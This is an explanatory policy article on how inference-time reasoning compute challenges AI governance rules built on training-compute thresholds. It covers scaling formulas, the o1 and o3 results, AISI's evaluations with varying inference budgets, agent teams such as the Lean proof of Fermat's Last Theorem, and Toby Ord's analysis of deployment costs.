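# Inference-time reasoning compute and the governance focus on training runs

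## Why AI rules were built around training runs

In AI policy, *compute* means the calculations chips perform to train or run an AI model, or the chips' capacity to perform them. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and California have used it to decide which models need oversight. Each set a threshold and put extra duties on developers whose models took more compute than that to train, though the US has since dropped its version. These thresholds are part of compute governance, the broader effort to steer AI through the hardware it depends on.

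In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it can use more compute while it runs. The laws measure compute during training, before this extra compute is used. People disagree about how much this weakens the laws, and understanding the dispute requires a few terms, two formulas and the original argument for focusing on training.

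### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly more accurate. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

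After training, the developer deploys the model by making it available to users or using it in-house. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it does not change the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning also involves some inference, because the model has to run to make its attempts. Until 2024 this inference used little compute, and most estimates of training compute left it out.

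Compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

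Both rules of thumb for estimating a model's compute go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. That pass costs about twice as much as the first, another 4 FLOP per parameter. So:

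- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) calls the training formula, usually written C = 6ND, the common approximation. Both formulas leave out computation that grows with the amount of text in the model's context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models had a context of only 1,024 tokens. The factor of 2 is more of an underestimate for a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens before answering. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, the formulas should count only the parameters in use.

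Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with that model takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about 45 billion answers. At full speed, a single A100 could compute one answer in under a second, while the training run would take about 48,000 A100s a week.

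Even a 100,000-token answer, the length of a novel, uses less than a four-hundred-millionth of the compute of the training run. But a service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would match the training run in 45 days, after 45 billion answers, or in four and a half days if the answers were ten times as long. On these two formulas, total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cumulative inference compute for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

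### How strategists settled on training compute

Interest in compute began with measurements of its growth. In 2018, *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, tracked how fast the largest training runs were growing. Later work estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards. In March 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield reported in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute behind leading systems had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

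Kaplan and colleagues showed why training compute matters. They trained many language models of different sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. As compute rose, loss fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer chose the model size well and had enough data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such regular relationships, known as scaling laws, let people estimate how a run will turn out before paying for it.

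Compute might be useful for both measuring and controlling AI development, as Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, explained in an interview published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). AI needs algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to quantify. For example, 700 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 700 gigabytes of Reddit are very different to train on. Chips are physical objects that can each do a limited number of operations a second, and when one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Officials can therefore count chips and withhold them. The supply chain is also narrow. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Heim estimated that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of those chips.

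Chips are just as countable when they run models as when they train them, but training stood out because it happened in a small number of large runs that a regulator could watch. A frontier run in 2023, as Heim described it, used more than a thousand chips for a couple of months, and probably fewer than thirty actors in the world were doing this. Inference comes in small pieces that can run on separate machines in different places.

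Heim acknowledged that the plan could fail if a new algorithm let everybody train a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, on a smartphone. The threat he and Wiblin focused on most was cheaper training, which remains a separate problem from inference.

### The lines that governments drew

The first compute threshold to take effect was in US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government when they were developing or planning such a model, describe how they protected its parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order also set a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters, measured in operations per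 second, and required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date. Heim and Koessler noted that, as of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the 10^26 threshold. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

The other main thresholds are these:

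- The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
- California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used 10^26.
- California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses 10^26 as well.
- The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped a few months later, also drew its line at 10^26.

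The hundred-billion-parameter model in the example above takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the European threshold. Training it on about a ninth more data would put it over.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of training compute thresholds. They argue that training compute correlates with loss, loss with a model's capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that a threshold should determine which models are tested for dangerous capabilities and assessed for risk, and that the results should determine what the developer has to do.

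Compute is practical for that first job. Developers can calculate it easily from a model's specifications. They know it before release and can estimate it before training starts, because runs that use tens of thousands of chips require planning. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the data or the design. Compute also tracks spending. At rental prices that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels exclude university groups and most start-ups. Indicators such as capability tests and user numbers are better measures of danger, but they arrive late or cost a lot to obtain. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, placing special duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users.

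Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. To stay under a compute threshold, a developer has to train with less compute, which makes the model worse. If the threshold were based on a test score instead, the developer might lower the score without making the model much less useful.

The argument about small firms will weaken over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 some 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. One firm can make many of these models, but a fixed threshold still covers more of them each year because training budgets are growing, not because of inference.

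The whole case for rules based on training runs assumes that a model's ability is largely fixed once training ends, and inference bears on that assumption. *The Inference Gap*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, finds the assumption in the EU's AI Act and in AI companies' own safety policies, both of which treat capability as "determined primarily at training time". If the assumption is wrong, knowing a model's training compute before release no longer gives a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. The argument about gaming also weakens, because a developer could train below the compute threshold and recover some of the lost ability by running the model for longer.

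Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws described pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute used (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so they thought counting each round would be burdensome. They knew that techniques applied after pre-training could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. But they expected such gains to lift all models by roughly the same amount, and thought it unlikely that a smaller model would overtake one with orders of magnitude more pre-training. They accepted that pre-training might one day matter less, but expected any such shift to be gradual. That version of their paper is dated August 2024, a little over a month before o1 was released. GovAI, where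 both worked, has since published an *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, which says that the assumptions behind thresholds may be breaking down.

### Hooker's objection, and what the reply leaves open

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, raised this point in July 2024, before o1 was released. Her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* opposed the whole approach. Hooker (2024) argued that thresholds based on training compute miss the compute people spend afterwards to get more out of a model. They can ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer, have it reason step by step, or give it whole books to consult. They can also use a strong model to write training material for a smaller one. Hooker argued that all of this can change what a model can do, and that the thresholds then in force ignored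 it.

That last technique uses inference to produce training data for another model, whereas the others use inference when somebody runs the finished product. Hooker calls both "inference-time compute", but a rule that covered one could easily miss the other.

Inference is not the largest part of Hooker's complaint, and much of the essay concerns efficiency. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years, and Meta's Llama-3, at 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon at 180 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because parameter count does not measure compute. By the formula above, a model a tenth the size trained on ten times the data uses the same amount of compute. Some of the small models that Hooker presents as beating large ones will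 have had very long training runs, which a compute threshold would count. Better data and methods also explain some of the improvement, and to that extent Hooker's objection holds.

Hooker's criticism of the specific numbers is stronger. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure. The US order's lower threshold for biology was already outdated, because one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without seeming much riskier than its predecessors. Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes with each year's models, combined with other measures of risk.

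Heim and Koessler answered that the essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same reply at more length: a filter does not have to be exact, because a second stage of testing can clear models that turn out to be harmless. Even Cohere's own policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), grants that many supporters of thresholds already call compute an imperfect proxy.

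This seems to be a good answer to the objection that the threshold catches too many models, but it does much less about dangerous models that fall below the threshold. For those models, the second stage never starts, so nobody has to run the tests that would have exposed the danger. Inference-time compute produces this kind of error because it makes models more capable after the filter has let them through.

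Both sides relied on the same estimate, the five-to-twenty-fold gain. Hooker took it as proof that thresholds miss something large. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to allow for such gains when setting thresholds, by evaluating models with the enhancements already applied. They also suggested that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude in case the techniques improved. Whether such a buffer is still big enough depends on how much extra inference it takes to make up for a smaller training run.

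*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives later figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is about fourteen times as many tokens, though the gap in FLOP is smaller if the models with less training were also smaller, as they usually are. Extra tokens helped less and less and eventually stopped helping, and at any given number of tokens the models with more training compute scored higher. A threshold on training compute therefore still sorts models in roughly the right order, but a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute can match one at the threshold, at least on a test like this, if someone pays for the extra tokens.

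## OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the growth of computing spent while a model runs

The test performance of OpenAI's o1 depended on how much compute it could use on each question. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave results for o1 with different amounts of inference compute.

### How o1 learned to reason

Earlier language models could work through a problem step by step if a user asked them to, but over long stretches they tended to repeat themselves or drift into errors. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 better at this written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when it was stuck. OpenAI's announcement does not explain the algorithm in any detail, so outsiders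 had to guess how the company scored the model's attempts.

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. The first plots accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the second against the compute used while answering, which OpenAI calls test-time compute. Accuracy climbs steadily in both. The first chart fits what Kaplan and colleagues had found about pre-training. In the second, the improvement comes from letting the trained model run for longer, which researchers call inference scaling.

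The compute axis in both charts is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that

- accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 20 and a model scores 20 per cent when it uses one cent's worth of compute per question. It will score 40 per cent at ten cents, 60 per cent at a dollar and 80 per cent at ten dollars. The first 20 extra points cost nine cents and the last 20 cost nine dollars, though on the chart the two steps look the same. The line also has to bend eventually, because accuracy cannot go above 100 per cent.

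OpenAI reported three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME:

- 74 per cent with one attempt per problem
- 83 per cent when o1 made 64 attempts and the most common answer counted
- 93 per cent when o1 made 1,000 attempts and a separate scoring system, itself trained for the job, picked the best

The first increase in compute, 64-fold, therefore raised the score by 9 points. The score rose another 10 points with the next increase, about 16-fold, but the method of choosing among the answers also improved, so the two steps are not directly comparable.

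The same vote did much less for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1. GPT-4o's score rose from 9 per cent with one attempt to 13 per cent with 64, still far below o1's score with one attempt. Extra inference helped substantially on this exam only once training had produced a model that could use it. The gain also depended on the test. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions mentioned above, voting among 64 answers raised o1's score by less than one point, from 77.3 to 78.0 per cent.

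### o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 OpenAI showed a preview of its next reasoning model, o3, and let the nonprofit ARC Prize test it. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids that most people find easy and language models had found very hard. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results on 100 puzzles that it had kept private:

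| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger budget used about 172 times as much compute and raised the score by 11.8 points, or a little over 5 points for each tenfold increase. Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both budgets, so all of the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. Because many of these attempts could run in parallel, the time per puzzle rose only about tenfold.

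The costs are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when the test took place. ARC Prize has since revised its figures twice, most recently using the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for a later product, o3-pro. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one of the puzzles, so o3 was more expensive than a person at the time, even on the smaller budget. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's public training set, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that had helped. It did not think that compute alone explained the result, and wrote that running GPT-4 for longer could not have produced these scores.

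The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse than the preview, scoring 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize did not count that result. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, adjusted for chat and other products, and that customers could not use as much compute as the preview had. The difference in scores therefore has several causes, which nobody outside OpenAI can separate.

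These scores are now dated, but the episode shows why a model is hard to judge from outside. The company that owns a model can run it with far more compute than it sells to customers, so tests of the public product may miss what the company's own staff can do with it.

### Longer reasoning, parallel attempts and teams

There are three main ways to use more inference compute on a task. The model can reason for longer in a single attempt, building on its earlier steps. It can make many separate attempts in parallel, as o3 did, with some method for choosing among the results. Or many copies of the model can work as a team, dividing up a large job and passing results to one another. These copies are agents, meaning they can take actions, such as running code, and respond to what happens.

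Parallel attempts are the easiest to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

- 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent. A model that usually fails when tested once may therefore be quite dependable for someone who can afford to run it a few hundred times.

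However, the 63 per cent is only the chance that at least one of the hundred answers is correct, and somebody still has to identify it. Choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 1 per cent. A vote will usually fail too, because the correct answer appears about once and some wrong answer is likely to appear more often. Voting helped o1 on the AIME because its most common answer was usually right.

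A checker that makes mistakes is also less useful than it sounds. Suppose a model gets a task right once in every 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer and only 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker will on average accept one correct answer and about one wrong one, so an accepted answer has only about an even chance of being right.

Results from a programming contest show how much a model gains by recognising its good answers. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and ran it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same rules as the human contestants. It could submit 50 programs per problem, which it chose from a much larger set using tests and a trained scoring system. It earned 213 points, around the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average.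 When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model earned 362 points, enough for a gold medal. It no longer needed to select programs because the contest's grading system identified the good ones.

### Why returns level off

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a real test mixes easy tasks with hard ones and some that the model cannot do at all. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance on a third of the tasks, a 1 per cent chance on another third and no chance on the rest. With a perfect checker, it would solve 17 per cent of the tasks with one attempt each, 36 per cent with ten, 54 per cent with a hundred and 67 per cent with a thousand. For a while, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar amount, as in OpenAI's charts. After a thousand attempts, further attempts add almost nothing, because the model cannot do the remaining tasks.

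The gains from voting level off sooner because, once there are enough votes to establish which answer the model gives most often, further votes only confirm it, even if it is wrong.

Longer reasoning has limits. A model may use the rest of its computing budget building on an early mistake, or keep returning to the same answer. Its context window also limits how much text it can take into account at once. To continue past that limit, it has to work from a summary of its earlier work, which can leave out something it needs.

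### Tests that vary the inference budget

Until recently, most evaluators of AI agents set one limit on tokens or time and reported one score. That was reasonable when models stopped making progress early, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this approach no longer worked well for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reported tests that the institute ran alongside the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less.

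Success rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the budget, a logarithmic pattern like the one in o1's chart. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. By the formula given earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters would use 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the compute in the example training run.

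In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, tried the same approach in other fields. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands to a computer), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Each model had ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended if the model kept giving the same answer. In five of the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right or, on HealthBench, how well it had scored. In the other five, it got no such feedback.

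The researchers also worked out the result of dividing the largest budget among ten shorter runs. The last two columns of the table compare that with a single long run.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Success, one long run | Success, ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
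| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains in the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

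HealthBench has the largest gain from ten short runs, but that gain may be hard to get in practice. A set of ten runs counts as a success if any one of them succeeds, so the gain depends on someone picking out the best answer, which a patient asking for medical advice usually cannot do. Even in the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer along the way. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing resubmission added 25 points with feedback on whether the answer was correct and 9 points without it.

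They also reanalysed AISI's hacking tests. On a set of 71 short tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a long simulated attack with 32 steps, two models levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens. These were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

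AISI's *More compute, more capability* later measured the effect in human working time. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of hacking task the model completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the upward trend in time horizons over the past year's models was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

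Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI found this both in its own hacking tasks and in 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. In that test, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. However, AISI's March report noted that METR's results pointed to weaker gains from extra tokens on some software tasks.

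AISI thinks the gains from extra inference are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in code, hacking and mathematics. An attacker hacking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, and can try again. Someone using a model to design a biological weapon might need slow laboratory work to find out whether a design works, so repeated attempts would help much less. Results from hacking tests therefore probably overstate how much extra inference would help someone design a biological weapon.

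These tests give one reason to use training compute as a first filter, since better models gain more from inference compute and a weak model can keep failing at a task however many tokens it gets. But inference compute makes the second stage, the testing itself, harder. If the testers set too small a budget, they may clear a model that can do dangerous things when someone spends more on it. The problem can also grow after the test, since a budget that only a large company can afford today may be cheap in a few years.

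### Agent teams in 2026

The largest uses of inference made public in 2026 involved teams of agents. In August, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but for a computer to check it, every step had to be written in a formal language called Lean, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The agents' proof is 13 million lines long.

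Adding agents had not been enough by itself. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University. The platform kept a map of which theorems depended on which others, so each agent could see what needed proving next. It also let agents search for results that others had already proved.

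Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that some agents wrote statements of intermediate theorems, and others usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

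The run used about six billion output tokens, close to the number o3 had used on a hundred grid puzzles twenty months earlier. At $50 per million, they would cost $300,000, not counting the text the agents read. Anthropic has not said how large the model is. If it used 100 billion parameters for each token, writing the output would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/7,000 of the compute in the example training run.

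This was close to an ideal job for a team of agents. They had a published proof to follow, the work split into thousands of pieces, and Lean could check each piece immediately. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant to do the same job. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what can now be formalised.

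Findings in biology can't be checked instantly in this way. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced that agents searching DNA databases had found an unusual set of enzymes. The set resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences and that researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory. The search took 21 hours, so the agents worked for at most about 20,000 hours in total.

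It is disputed how much of the discovery the agents made themselves. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations. Until the dispute is settled, the search is better evidence of how many agents a company can run at once than of what they can discover unaided.

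Tokens can also be a poor measure of agents' compute use, because agents can run other programs. In another Anthropic project, Claude used open-source design software to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the models had up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for one 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running throughout. At full speed, that is roughly 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, dozens of times the estimate above for the Fermat proof, and most of it may not have produced any text.

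Published costs for research by AI vary widely. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. But, as Willison pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried a hundred at that price and solved ten, each solution would have cost about $20,000.

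## Toby Ord's analysis of inference at deployment and inside training

A company can use extra inference compute on its users' tasks or to train its next model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that the consequences for governance depend mainly on this choice. He first made the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which Forethought published in February 2025. GovAI published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that October.

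In February Ord wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds, but in his October revision he wrote only that it would "potentially undermine" it. He added that regulators need not give up thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still take a lot of compute to train.

Both versions start from reports in late 2024 that pre-training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running out of good text. In February Ord considered a future in which pre-trained models stay at about GPT-4's level, and in October he raised that level to GPT-5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives the premise some support, since a flagship model normally uses more training compute than its predecessor. But Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more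 again, once the company had learned how to scale up post-training.

### More compute for every task

A developer pays for pre-training once, but pays for inference again with every task. Most of Ord's predictions about deployment follow from this difference. The Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two, with each increase counted in orders of magnitude:

- effective increase = increase in pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference

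Each order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to increasing pre-training by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25. Earlier estimates of this multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1, and Ord warned that the gain depends heavily on the task.

After training a model, a company can run it on the same chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies at once. If each task takes 100 times more inference, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000 at the same speed, or all million 100 times more slowly. Either way, the new model would have less effect on the world in its first weeks.

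The first human-level systems would also cost more to run. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Ord supposed that transformative AI needs 10,000 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and that a system trained that way would cost a dollar an hour to run. If developers reached the same ability through inference instead, the system might cost $10,000 an hour. Companies would immediately hand over all kinds of jobs at a dollar an hour, but very few would at $10,000. Researchers and governments could then study the system before it became cheap enough to transform the economy.

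The example assumes that a model becomes ten times as expensive to use for each tenfold increase in pre-training that the developer replaces with inference. Ord's rule of thumb gives a similar figure of about 8.5. Replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training takes about 27 times as much inference, but the larger pre-training run would normally have produced a model about 3.2 times the size, which would cost 3.2 times as much to run. The net increase is therefore 27 divided by 3.2.

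Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. If the estimated rates hold, a system that costs 100 times too much to be useful becomes affordable in two to three years, and one that costs 10,000 times too much in four to six. Epoch adds that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

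Ord told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect the high price to last, so he and Epoch disagree less than they seem to. The delay he described would still give governments some time, probably a few years at most.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raised a related worry. METR's charts show agents completing increasingly long tasks but omit the cost, which may be rising even faster than task length. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session, he called his evidence for this weak. A reply, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that costs can rise without inference scaling. A longer task takes an agent more steps, just as it takes a person more hours, and the agent may be no more expensive relative to the person.

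AISI's hacking tests are consistent with that reply. Each attempt in the March 2026 tests cost $10. Even if the models that managed 14-hour tasks cost several times that, they were far cheaper than a skilled person, so in this field, at least, AI did not stay more expensive than human labour for long.

### Stolen models, open models and unequal access

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the chips to run the model. If inference makes up most of the total cost, the theft saves relatively little. Ord applied the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If these models need huge amounts of inference to perform well, they become less useful to ordinary users and also less dangerous.

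In October he added an exception for people who misuse a model and need only a few hard tasks done, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. His compute calculation shows why they could use far more inference per task. A company that doubles the inference for every customer may nearly double its total compute use, but someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before inference used as much compute as pre-training. Inference scaling therefore increases the number of models that could be good enough for such a task, including some that people could steal or download and run.

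For the most serious kinds of misuse, this exception seems more important than the general rule. Almost anyone can afford a hacking attempt at about $10, though extra inference may help less with biological weapons, where answers are harder to check. Falling prices also weaken the general rule. If the cost of an ability drops five- to tenfold a year, high running costs will limit the use of a stolen or open model for only a short time.

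Ord also expected richer users to get better AI. Scaling up pre-training makes every task more expensive, but a user can choose to spend 1,000 times the usual amount on inference for one mathematical problem and nothing extra on an email. By early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the subscription with the most inference. The gap has since widened at the top. The output tokens for the Fermat proof would cost about $300,000 at the price given earlier, which few customers could pay. A regulator assessing what a model can do therefore has to consider how much inference its richest users can buy.

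### Smaller data centres?

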